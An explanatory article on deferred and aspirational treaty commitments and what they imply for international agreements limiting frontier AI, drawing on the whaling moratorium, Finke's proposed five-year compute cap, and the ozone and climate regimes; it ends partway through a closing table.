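# Deferred and aspirational commitments in AI framework treaties that depend on later verification

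## What a deferred treaty commitment is

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Most treaties contain rules that apply as soon as the treaty takes effect. Some also contain promises about future rules, in which the parties undertake to hold talks, to regulate an activity once it becomes practicable, or to work out inspections for a ban that already applies. A deferred commitment is a binding treaty clause whose content, verification or start the parties leave to a later decision. An aspirational clause is weaker because it states a goal without a definite duty to reach it. The two often appear in the same treaty, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge what the states have promised.

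The limits that researchers most often propose for AI agreements need checks that are not ready, so a treaty signed soon would have to leave part of its checking for later. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and that many would make a developer's permission to continue depend on test results. They also report that researchers generally consider the science of such testing immature. Rival governments have not yet agreed on any way to measure each other's training runs.

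### How a treaty comes to bind

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules. Negotiators first adopt a text, either with the consent of every state that took part in drafting it or, at an international conference, by a two-thirds vote. Governments then sign. For most major treaties, signing does not yet bind a state to the treaty's terms, but it legally obliges the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless the state makes clear that it will not join.

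A state consents to a treaty by ratifying it, which means formally accepting it as binding. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the gap between signing and ratifying gives a government time to seek approval at home and to pass the laws that the treaty requires.

Even after ratifying a treaty, a state may have no obligations under it for a while, because the treaty must also enter into force. For treaties with many members, this usually requires a fixed number of ratifications, sometimes including those of particular states, and often a waiting period after that. Once the treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith, but it does not bind states that have not joined.

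These steps take time even for treaties that do not concern weapons. Negotiators adopted the agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction on 19 June 2023. It met its conditions for entry into force on 19 September 2025, and the United Nations gave 17 January 2026 as the date it would take effect, about thirty-one months after adoption. If a treaty promises inspections "within two years of entry into force", nobody therefore knows at the time of drafting when that deadline will fall. States that want to act sooner can agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, but any of them can end that arrangement for itself by announcing that it does not intend to become a party.

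### Framework conventions and protocols

Some treaties consist largely of deferred commitments by design. A framework convention sets aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, identifies at least three kinds of clause in a typical framework convention. The first sets objectives. The second makes broad commitments, such as to take "measures" or develop policies, which are binding in this vague form as soon as the convention enters into force. The third creates bodies to continue the process, usually a secretariat and a conference of the parties, which is a regular meeting of member states that can adopt rules and protocols.

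A protocol under a framework convention is a separate treaty. It binds only the states that consent to it, and in most cases only parties to the parent convention may join. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits substances that deplete the ozone layer and was adopted under a framework convention of 1985. A treaty can also authorize its conference of the parties to settle details by decision, without another round of ratification.

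According to the United Nations Treaty Collection guide, the framework method makes treaty-making simpler and faster. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, doubts this because protocols remain subject to ordinary treaty law and practice, so the form itself does not make them easier to negotiate. The dates that Villalobos and Maas collected fit her view better, since they suggest that protocols can follow quickly under a framework convention but that the form alone does not make this happen. The Montreal Protocol entered into force within four months of its parent convention, while the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases entered into force eleven years after the climate convention did, and the Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources twenty-one years after the biodiversity convention.

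A treaty can be complete on one matter and deferred on another. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste sets precise duties on transport, but its negotiators left liability for damage to a later protocol. It therefore makes more sense to judge single clauses than whole treaties.

### Verification between states that distrust each other

Verification is how states find out whether others are keeping an agreement. Friendly states can often rely on annual reports, but rivals need stronger evidence because the state with the most reason to cheat would be writing its own report. They look for evidence that the other side cannot easily fake, such as satellite photographs, seismic recordings of an underground explosion, or counts by inspectors who have visited a missile base. Deciding whether the evidence amounts to a violation is then a political judgement as well as a technical one.

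To be useful, verification must detect a violation early enough for the other parties to respond before the violator gains a lasting advantage. It must also protect the inspected state's legitimate secrets. These requirements conflict, because inspectors with unrestricted access would miss little but would also learn a great deal unrelated to the treaty. Working out a compromise takes technical development as well as diplomacy, and states that already agree on a limit may not want to wait for it.

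Villalobos and Maas observe that treaties on weapons of mass destruction generally include fuller verification mechanisms in the agreement itself, whereas most framework conventions have a weak mechanism or none. For example, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which confines nuclear weapons to the five states that had tested them by then, requires the other parties to accept inspection of their nuclear material.

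### Five kinds of forward-looking clause

Clauses about the future differ in what the parties must do and in the trigger, meaning the date, event or finding that makes a deferred commitment fall due. Most of these clauses belong to one of five kinds.

The loosest kind of commitment is a goal stated in the preamble, the introductory passage before the numbered articles. In the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, the original parties said they were seeking "the discontinuance of all test explosions of nuclear weapons for all time". Failing to reach that goal does not breach the treaty. The goal still has some legal use, because article 31 of the United Nations convention on treaty law makes the preamble part of the context for interpreting the binding articles. Articles can also contain aspirational clauses, such as the one in the 1992 climate convention that sets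 the objective of "stabilization of greenhouse gas concentrations in the atmosphere" without giving a figure or a year.

A duty to negotiate goes further. In article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. A state breaks this promise if it refuses to negotiate or only pretends to, but not if it negotiates seriously and fails to reach agreement. Lawyers contrast the duty to negotiate with a duty to conclude, which is the much heavier obligation to reach the agreement under negotiation.

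Some clauses require the parties to set up a regime when a specified event occurs. In the standard example, the Moon Agreement of 1979, the parties undertake to establish an international regime for the exploitation of lunar resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". The states deferred both the content of the regime and its start. The trigger depends on the state of technology, and the wording leaves open who decides when it has been met.

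In other treaties, the parties accept a rule and leave its details to a later meeting. The Kyoto Protocol allows certain states to trade emission allowances, and under article 17 the conference of the parties "shall define the relevant principles, modalities, rules and guidelines". The drafters named the responsible body and its task, which is more than the Moon Agreement offers, but they set no deadline in that article. If the meeting acts by consensus, any member can also block a decision, so a clause like this can stall even when most of the states want it to work.

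The last type is a ban whose verification is left for later. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The prohibition is complete and has applied since 1975, but the convention did not establish an inspectorate. The deferral is explicit in the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, whose parties "shall designate a competent international authority or authorities" to verify that a member has eliminated its weapons programme.

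The kind of clause also affects how much harm a delay does. A ban binds its parties while they argue about inspections, so at least the law is clear in the meantime. A promise to create a regime leaves a gap in the law unless the drafters add an interim rule on what states may do until the promise is fulfilled. Without one, the state that moves fastest can benefit from the delay and has little reason to end it.

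### Two rival expectations

Defenders of deferred commitments expect them to keep options open until knowledge and trust have grown. Villalobos and Maas set out this reasoning for AI, starting from a dilemma David Collingridge described around 1980. Regulators know too little about a young technology's effects to write good rules, and by the time they know enough, the technology has become hard to change. A detailed treaty written in haste could fix early guesses in law for decades, since multilateral treaties are very difficult to amend. States can instead sign a framework covering what they agree on now and write the harder part in later protocols, with better science. Meanwhile, doubtful states are part of the process and have a right to take part in the next round, and the conference of the parties can fill gaps gradually.

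Sceptics expect instead that states will take credit for such clauses now and never deliver, with ministers leaving the difficult part to successors who did not choose it. Villalobos and Maas favour a framework convention for AI, in a hybrid form that includes checks from the outset where states can agree on them, but several of their points support the sceptics. They warn of "empty institutions" that exist without functioning, and of governments that treat a minimum duty as the most they need to do. Citing Matz-Lück, they add that negotiators choose a framework because they are already in a political stalemate, so they will face the same dispute when they negotiate protocols.

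None of these failures requires bad faith. Accusing states of taking credit attributes a motive to them, which is hard to establish from the record of a negotiation. But we can observe how they behave once their stated reason for waiting has gone. If they deferred a rule because nobody knew how to check it, they should adopt it fairly soon after a working method arrives, whereas if they did not want to accept the burden of complying, they will find another objection.

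To judge whether deferral does harm, it is fairer to compare a treaty with what the same states would otherwise have signed than to count unkept promises. States defer the subjects on which they disagree most, so we would expect them to break many of these promises even if deferral did no harm. On a contested subject, the alternative may be no agreement, and Villalobos and Maas rely on this argument when they suggest that almost any agreement might be better than none. That is probably too generous as a general rule, because a treaty with little substance can reduce the pressure to negotiate a stronger one.

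### What counts as fulfilment

Legal compliance is too weak a standard for choosing between these expectations, because a government can satisfy a duty to negotiate by talking in good faith for fifty years without reaching an agreement. In the fuller sense, a commitment is fulfilled when the regime the clause pointed to exists, and four tests measure how fully it does.

1. A text agreed: the states have adopted the protocol, decision or set of rules that the clause called for.
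2. The text in force: enough states have ratified it, or, where no ratification is necessary, the decision has taken effect.
3. The main states inside: the states whose conduct matters most to the aim have accepted it. For nuclear testing these are the states with nuclear weapons. For the most advanced AI they would include at least the United States and China.
4. The checking at work: inspectors, instruments or reviewers are producing findings that the other parties can use. Inspection rules that nobody has yet applied do not pass.

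Regimes pass these tests in different orders. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has an agreed text and a working network of monitoring stations, but it has never entered into force because several of the states whose ratification it requires have withheld it. The Biological Weapons Convention is in force among the main military powers but has no inspectors. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force in 2005 without the United States, then the largest emitter. A single verdict of "kept" or "broken" would hide these differences, which drafters need to see because the remedies differ. For example, requiring fewer ratifications will help a treaty enter into force but will not bring in a great power that prefers to stay out.

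## Deciding what to put off: the limits, the checks or the terms for lifting the limits

States that want a limit they cannot yet verify can choose from three designs. With deferred limits, they promise to limit an activity once they know how to verify compliance. With deferred checks, they accept the limit at once and leave inspections for later. With deferred terms, they accept the limit at once but leave open what must happen before they raise or lift it (the relaxation condition).

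A treaty can combine these designs. An AI agreement that capped training computation next year would probably have to defer both the checks and the terms for lifting the cap, because governments also lack a shared view of when larger training runs would be safe.

### Who gains from delay

Deferred limits favour a state that expects to be stronger by the time it has to negotiate. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, makes the related point that a state that expects to grow more powerful gives something up by accepting a treaty that is costly to leave. A state that expects a rival to overtake it should want the limit early. Each government's preference therefore depends on how strong it expects to be relative to its rivals in five years, which may differ a good deal from its position now.

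Deferring the checks favours a state that can break the limits undetected. Journalists, courts and departing employees expose some violations in open societies, so an open state gives a closed rival more assurance than it gets in return. This imbalance exists even if nobody cheats. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have been bound by unverified limits since 1975.

When a treaty defers the terms for lifting a limit, who benefits depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. If the limit stays in force until they adopt new terms, any group large enough to block a decision can make a temporary limit permanent. If the limit lapses on a fixed date, the states that want it gone only have to wait. Drafters can easily overlook this choice because, at signing, everyone expects to agree later.

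### Why states leave gaps in treaties

Economists call a contract complete if it states what each party must do in every situation that might arise, which no real contract does. Koremenos (2009) applies this idea to treaties in a working paper, *The Continent of International Law*, and takes three explanations from the economic literature: people cannot think of every possible situation, deciding what to do in each one takes effort, and so does describing each one precisely enough for an outsider to recognise it. The third problem is familiar in AI, where governments might agree that dangerous systems should be delayed but be unable to define "dangerous" in a way that an inspector could apply.

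Domestic courts can fill such gaps when a dispute arises. States cannot assume that a court will be available to them, so Koremenos expected them to provide for arbitration or adjudication more often in treaties that leave more open. She scored 142 agreements for completeness, using their length, precision, annexes, references to other agreements and the complexity of the problem they addressed. When she added the scores, she found no relationship between completeness and these provisions (a correlation of -0.027). When she used factor analysis, which extracts what several measures have in common, the correlation was -0.451 and statistically significant. This gives her idea some support, but it needs more testing because the result depends on how the measures are combined.

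States also handle an uncertain future by limiting how long a treaty lasts. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos (2001) modelled states that do not know how an agreement will divide its gains but learn this from experience. In the model, greater uncertainty makes states more likely to want a limited term followed by renegotiation. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) tested a version of this idea on a random sample of treaties and found that states use fixed terms more when uncertainty is high and when they are more averse to risk, and less when fixed terms are burdensome.

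Koremenos's later data cover 234 agreements concluded between 1925 and 2004, drawn at random from the United Nations Treaty Series. One group of coders judged what problem each agreement addressed and another recorded its provisions, so that the provisions would not influence judgments about the problem. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) reports that 60 per cent of the agreements faced high uncertainty about future conditions, and that more often than not the parties chose a fixed term. Her later book, which has the same title as her working paper, gives the share of fixed-term agreements by subject. Just over half of environmental agreements have a fixed term, against more than 80 per cent of economic ones. Security treaties resemble the environmental ones. In *Networked Nonproliferation*, Onderco (2021) cites her work and puts the time-limited share at about half,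 with an average term of five years.

Her best illustration is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. Both groups could accept quotas that would soon expire. The parties changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent between the first agreement and the last. In her view, the fixed term made the commitment more credible, because every state had reason to keep a bargain it could reopen in a few years.

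Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, reanalysed the data from Koremenos's 2005 study and considered a factor she had left out, whether the parties already had agreements with each other. States with such a history used fixed terms more often and exit clauses less often, and the history also changed how much uncertainty mattered. If the pattern holds for AI, rivals with little record of cooperation will be harder to persuade to sign a treaty without an exit clause.

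There are two further reasons to be cautious about applying this research to deferred commitments. Koremenos excluded agreements whose main purpose was to arrange other negotiations, as well as agreements too vague for anyone to tell whether a state had performed. Those are the purest deferred commitments, so her findings are of little use in assessing them. Her theory of fixed terms also concerns uncertainty about future conditions. Her coders found this in 68 per cent of the 25 security agreements in the 2009 sample, but found uncertainty about the other parties' behaviour in only 8 per cent. An AI limit would involve both kinds of uncertainty. A five-year term lets a government escape a bad bargain, but it doesn't help anyone detect a hidden data centre.

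### Whether compliance means anything

States keep most of their treaties. Some scholars have concluded from this that enforcement matters less than clear rules and practical help, since many breaches are not deliberate. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance is high but rejected the conclusion. They argued that compliance is often high because states write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, so a good record may only show that the commitments were shallow.

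Deferring the limits is an extreme case, since a state can comply for years without changing anything it does. Its record is then no evidence of how it would behave once the limits constrained it. Deferring the checks or the terms for lifting the limits gives better evidence, because the parties have to give something up from the start. Without checks, though, nobody can be sure that they have done so.

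A long or permanent treaty does not necessarily require more change from its parties than a short one. Koremenos points out that the short-term coffee agreements arguably required more than the permanent convention against racial discrimination did.

### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented to show how the parts of a deferred clause fit together. Suppose two states sign a treaty that promises a limit as soon as they can check it. The chance that the checks get built is 60 per cent. If that happens, there is a 50 per cent chance that both states still want the agreement. By then the activity has advanced, so a limit would bring only 70 per cent of the benefit that it would have brought at signing. The expected worth of the clause is

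0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21

or about a fifth of the worth of a fully checked limit today. Each factor looks tolerable alone, but the product is low.

If the treaty also imposes an interim limit while the parties work on the checks, more of the benefit should remain, because the activity has slowed. The parties are also more likely to still agree, since neither has pulled far ahead and their companies have invested less in what the treaty would forbid. The interim limit could help or hinder work on the checks. States that are giving something up have more reason to find out whether others are doing the same, but governments may also treat the problem as solved and stop paying for research.

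| Illustrative case | Checks get built | Parties still agree | Benefit left | Worth of the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interim limit | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Interim limit, same effort on checks | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| Interim limit, less effort on checks | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, the clause is worth at least as much with the interim limit as without it, provided the chance of getting the checks doesn't fall below one in three. The interim limit may, however, make states less willing to sign. The treaty with the limit is the better choice only if it is at least 56 per cent as likely to win their consent as the treaty without it (0.21 divided by 0.378). The calculation leaves out the effects of the interim limit during the wait, which are beneficial if everyone keeps it and harmful if only one side does.

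When parties defer the terms for lifting a limit, the limit is already in place. They still have to find a sound way to relax it and then agree to use that method. In the longest-running example, the parties found a method but could not agree to use it.

### The whaling moratorium

The member states of the International Whaling Commission set catch limits under a 1946 convention. In 1982 they voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to stop commercial whaling from the 1985/86 season. According to the Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, members had struggled to agree on catch limits because the science was uncertain, and they also disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Better science could settle only the dispute over catch limits.

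The decision, in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, set commercial catch limits at zero for that season "and thereafter". It also committed the Commission, "by 1990 at the latest", to assess the effects on whale stocks and "consider modification of this provision". The deadline therefore applied to assessing the effects and considering a change, while the zero limit had no end date. Changing the limit required three-quarters of the votes cast, so just over a quarter of the voting members could keep it in place indefinitely.

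The scientific work took longer than planned, but in 1992 the Commission accepted a draft specification for the Revised Management Procedure, a formula that calculates safe catches from estimates of whale numbers and records of past hunting. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) recalls that the older rules had proved deficient and that the Commission had committed itself to the assessment when it adopted the moratorium. After the 1994 meeting, *Whales for missiles*, an article in the animal-protection newspaper Animal People, judged that the Commission was perhaps less than a year from ending the moratorium.

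Instead, the limit stayed at zero. A campaign group's *2013 International Whaling Commission Fact Sheet* notes that the Commission approved the formula in 1994 but never wrote it into the Schedule, the binding list of rules. Many members wanted a supervision scheme first, with international observers and ways to trace whale products, to check that whalers kept to their quotas. They negotiated over it for more than a decade and reached an impasse in 2006.

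Part of the difficulty was practical. Any commercial catch violates a commercial limit of zero, but checking a quota requires counting the catch. Relaxing a limit can therefore require more verification than imposing it did. The same could be true of AI, since it may be easier to verify that a data centre is idle than that it is running only permitted work.

States that wanted to hunt whales found ways around the moratorium. Norway had formally objected to it, so was not bound by it, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the Commission in 1992 and, according to EBSCO's reference article on the ban, rejoined in 2002. Japan withdrew its objection and, from the 1987/88 season, caught whales in the Antarctic under permits for scientific research. It left the convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

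The whaling moratorium has held most members to a zero limit for about four decades, so people who oppose whaling can reasonably call it a success. But it failed as a promise to work out terms for relaxing the limit. Some governments had supported a pause for scientific reasons while others wanted whaling to end, and the wording allowed them to vote together without deciding between the two. An AI pause could bring together a similar coalition, in which some governments would want time to make advanced systems safe and others might never want anyone to build them. A technical test for lifting the pause would satisfy only the first group.

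### Finke's terms for an AI agreement

Finke (2026) directly addresses deferred terms in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computation used to train an AI system, that some weaker states stay outside the agreement, and that no party can remotely shut down another's computers. The parties can relax the cap simply by raising the number, but it is harder to decide what should allow them to do so.

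He first surveyed earlier treaties: the 1991 START agreement on strategic nuclear arms, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate change, and the ozone convention with its Montreal Protocol. None includes a condition that would end the treaty because it had achieved its purpose. They mainly deal with a state that wants to leave before that point. His appendix contains two errors that don't affect this finding. It gives the notice period for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months rather than three, and says the naval treaty lasted 24 years rather than about 14.

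Finke then judged seven possible conditions by four standards. Accuracy means the condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies try to game it. Verifiability means everyone can tell when the parties have met it. The other two standards are how much freedom a condition leaves governments and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent. The ratings are his own qualitative judgements.

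| What would allow a higher cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom left to governments | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Nothing (no condition in the treaty) | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
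| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Conditions that the parties write later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It is the only condition he rates high on accuracy, the standard he weights most heavily, but he does not think anyone can yet write it down well. In one company's test of defences against misuse, which he discusses, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the treaty had relied on the earlier test, the parties might have raised the limit too soon.

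An expert council could judge preparedness instead, but governments might weigh the risks differently from the council. One government might care most about mass unemployment and another about losing control of an AI system. Finke expects states to see a council with the final say as a restriction on their sovereignty, which would make them less willing to join.

The alternative that Finke calls "deference to a later specification" is an agreement in two stages. The ozone convention also left the specifics for later, but it imposed no binding cuts in the meantime. He thinks AI moves too fast for this, so his version imposes the cap in the first stage and defers only the conditions for relaxing it. The parties would also learn from the first stage how the cap affects safety research. He does not rate accuracy or verifiability, since both depend on what the parties later write.

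He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions must address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption of society, and the parties themselves must accept them. If the parties cannot agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. If unanimity seems unlikely, he suggests letting a named group of states approve the move to the next phase.

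Any party could withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a state outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, which took about four months. This is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in a dataset he cites. If no outsider could realistically catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

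The whaling limit continues when members cannot agree, whereas Finke's cap ends unless the parties agree to keep it. Ending the cap by default protects governments from a permanent restriction they never accepted, without which they may refuse to sign. But it also lets a state that wants to resume development reject every proposed condition and wait for the cap to end. Finke rates a fixed time limit low on accuracy because companies that expect it to expire can spend the last years preparing for a rapid expansion. His own plan is vulnerable to the same problem. He offers no compromise default, such as keeping the cap but raising it slightly each year until the parties agree on something better.

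### Whether to begin with talks or with limits

A common objection to an AI treaty is that nobody can say what its technical rules would be. Supporters of early talks reply that this is normal, because governments usually start from a shared aim and work out the rules in negotiation, and many treaties include procedures for updating them. They point to states that wanted to avoid nuclear war and, over several decades, concluded treaties on testing, proliferation and missile numbers. They contrast this with the pandemic treaty proposed in 2021. Governments wanted different things from it, from fairer access to vaccines to stronger supply chains, and in the supporters' view it ended up with few real commitments.

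This is a good answer to the claim that states cannot begin negotiating. It is less persuasive as a guide to what they should sign, because a shared aim can hide a disagreement about when to stop. For AI, these supporters propose that nobody should build a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, until it is known to be safe. That aim leaves the terms for lifting the ban to be settled later, and states that share it may disagree about what those terms should be.

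Others think that signing a weak agreement first would waste the time available. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, has published a treaty with immediate limits, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. A note to the draft advises against smaller steps that only keep open the option of halting AI research later. It describes the situation as already out of hand and unlikely to become much clearer before it is too late. Even so, MIRI's governance team is working on proposals for governments that prefer smaller steps.

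In the illustrative calculation, the drafters' worry is mainly about how much benefit would remain after a delay. If waiting reduced it from 0.7 to 0.1, a deferred limit would be worth only 0.03, and almost any chance of an immediate limit would be preferable. If AI develops more slowly, the case for accepting whatever states are willing to sign is stronger. Since nobody knows the speed in advance, smaller steps are easiest to defend when they speed up work on verification, for example by funding inspection research or counting the most advanced chips. A treaty that only schedules more meetings doesn't improve the parties' ability to check a limit when they later want one.

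## Choosing a framework treaty that later protocols complete

A framework convention usually defers both the limits and the checks, and the illustrative calculation suggests that this is a poor bargain. But governments used one successfully to protect the ozone layer, which is the main reason people propose framework conventions for other problems. The climate treaties took the same approach, with much weaker results.

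### How a framework becomes binding

Once the convention has set up its institutions, the parties report what they produce, emit or regulate. Scientists review the evidence, and governments that want stricter rules use the findings to argue for them. The parties then adopt a negotiating mandate, which is a decision on what the talks should produce, which countries the result should bind and when the talks should finish. If the talks succeed, they produce a protocol with specific duties.

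Some protocols also let the parties tighten these duties by a decision that needs no new ratification. Without this power, every change has to go back to national governments, and often parliaments, for approval. That takes years and leaves the parties with different duties depending on which changes each has accepted.

### Ozone: from no cuts to a phase-out

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Treaty talks began in 1982, and governments soon disagreed. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in spray cans, as several of them had already done at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have restricted its producers little because they had capacity to spare.

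Neither side gave way, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 requires no cuts in CFCs. Finke rejects it as a model for AI for this reason. Its parties agree to take "appropriate measures", cooperate on research and exchange information. But the same conference adopted a non-binding resolution that asked the United Nations Environment Programme to convene talks on a CFC protocol, to be adopted in 1987 if possible, and urged states to control their emissions in the meantime.

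Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, thirty months after they adopted the Vienna Convention and a year before that convention entered into force. Slow ratification of a framework therefore need not delay work on its first protocol. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels and to halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries with low consumption could postpone the controls by ten years.

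The parties used the protocol's adjustment clause to turn this modest bargain into a phase-out. The clause lets them tighten the schedule for any chemical the protocol already lists. They must first try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. In the original text, that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after official notice. In 1990 the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996. In practice they have made these decisions by consensus, though a state that knows others can outvote it has less to gain by holding out. New chemicals still require an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

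From 1990, the protocol also banned imports of CFCs from states outside it, and it later extended the ban to exports and to some products containing CFCs. A state that stayed out to keep selling CFCs would therefore lose customers as more countries joined. China and India still held back at first, because they expected to pay for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the parties created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

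Negotiators had not decided how to treat states that broke the rules, so the protocol required the parties to approve a non-compliance procedure at their first meeting, in 1989. They missed that deadline, adopted an interim procedure in 1990 and agreed on the final one in 1992. Under it, a committee of ten parties hears cases brought by another party, the secretariat or the state that is struggling to comply, and can recommend anything from financial help to a suspension of treaty privileges. In 1995 Russia and several of its neighbours reported that they would miss the 1996 phase-out deadline. The parties offered help and attached conditions to Russia's trade in the controlled chemicals. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000.

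Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their own production and trade, and no international inspectorate visits factories, but scientists can check the reports against measurements of gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and a year later others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. A training run releases nothing into the atmosphere that other countries can sample, so an AI protocol that relied on national reports would lack this check.

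The ozone regime passes all four tests of fulfilment. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the parties have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals they set out to control. Scientists projected in a 2022 assessment that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

### Why it worked for ozone

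Many uses of CFCs had no commercial alternative in 1987, so the common explanation that industry had substitutes is only partly right. DuPont, the largest producer, had said the year before that it could develop alternatives in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Companies could therefore foresee profitable substitutes, and the Montreal Protocol gave them a reason to develop them.

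The small number of producers also helped. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a few other chemical companies made most of the rest. Governments could find out what each firm wanted and had few factories to regulate.

New science probably mattered more for the later cuts than for the first ones. British researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference. The report added urgency, but scientists did not firmly establish that CFCs caused the hole until after negotiators had adopted the protocol. The confirmation came in time for the 1990 phase-out decision.

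American leadership is harder to separate from the other causes. The United States had restricted CFC spray cans in 1978, and a lawsuit was pushing its government towards further rules at home. American firms preferred limits that also applied to their foreign competitors. The government led partly because its domestic law had already committed it to act.

One success can't show how much each of these mattered. But the climate negotiators used the same form of treaty and got a very different result, so the form alone can't explain Montreal's success. Cheap enough substitutes and the small number of producers seem to best explain the first cuts, while the adjustment clause seems to best explain how quickly the parties went further. AI resembles the ozone case in having few leading developers and few makers of advanced chips, but a government that gives up the most capable systems has no obvious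 substitute.

### Climate: delivered promises and rising emissions

The 1992 climate convention went slightly further than the Vienna Convention. Industrial countries agreed to adopt policies "with the aim of" returning their greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels. The wording was loose enough that missing the level was not clearly a breach. The convention required the first conference of the parties to review whether these commitments were adequate and called for a second review by the end of 1998.

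At the first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the parties found the commitments inadequate. Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, called for a protocol or other legal instrument with numerical limits for industrial countries, ready for adoption in 1997. It also ruled out new commitments for developing countries. Negotiators met the deadline in December 1997 with the Kyoto Protocol, which required industrial countries to cut their combined emissions to at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012.

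By then the United States had already rejected the protocol because of the mandate. Five months before Kyoto, the Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the country should not sign a protocol limiting industrial countries' emissions unless developing countries took on scheduled commitments in the same period. President Clinton's government signed anyway but never asked the Senate to approve the protocol, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol could enter into force only if it was ratified by industrial countries that had produced 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The American share was about 36 per cent, so once the United States refused, Russia could block the treaty with its 17 per cent until it ratified in late 2004.

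The negotiators had also left the rules for emissions trading and compliance unfinished. Talks on them collapsed in The Hague in 2000, and the parties reached agreement in Bonn and Marrakesh in 2001, after the American refusal. Under these rules, a state that exceeded its limit would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne, and a committee could suspend its right to trade. The committee suspended Greece in 2008 over defects in its emissions accounting. But the deduction, which was the larger penalty, would work only if there was a next period and the state was still in the treaty. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw.

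The countries that stayed met their targets, some by buying allowances and others because their industry collapsed after 1990. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Villalobos and Maas cite research suggesting that the convention's lack of concrete obligations contributed to the delay in cutting emissions.

In 2011 the parties adopted a new mandate for an agreement "applicable to all Parties", due by 2015. They met this deadline too, with the Paris Agreement. Every state sets its own target and must submit a new one every five years, but has no legal duty to achieve it. These obligations were weak enough for both the United States and China to join, and the agreement entered into force within a year. Even so, the United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and gave notice of withdrawal again in January 2025.

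The two regimes left many tasks to later meetings:

| Deferred task | Deadline in the text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol on CFCs | 1987, if possible | Adopted in 1987 |
| Ozone non-compliance procedure | First meeting, 1989 | Interim in 1990, final in 1992 |
| Decision on whether to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them | Within five years | Judged not feasible in 1993 |
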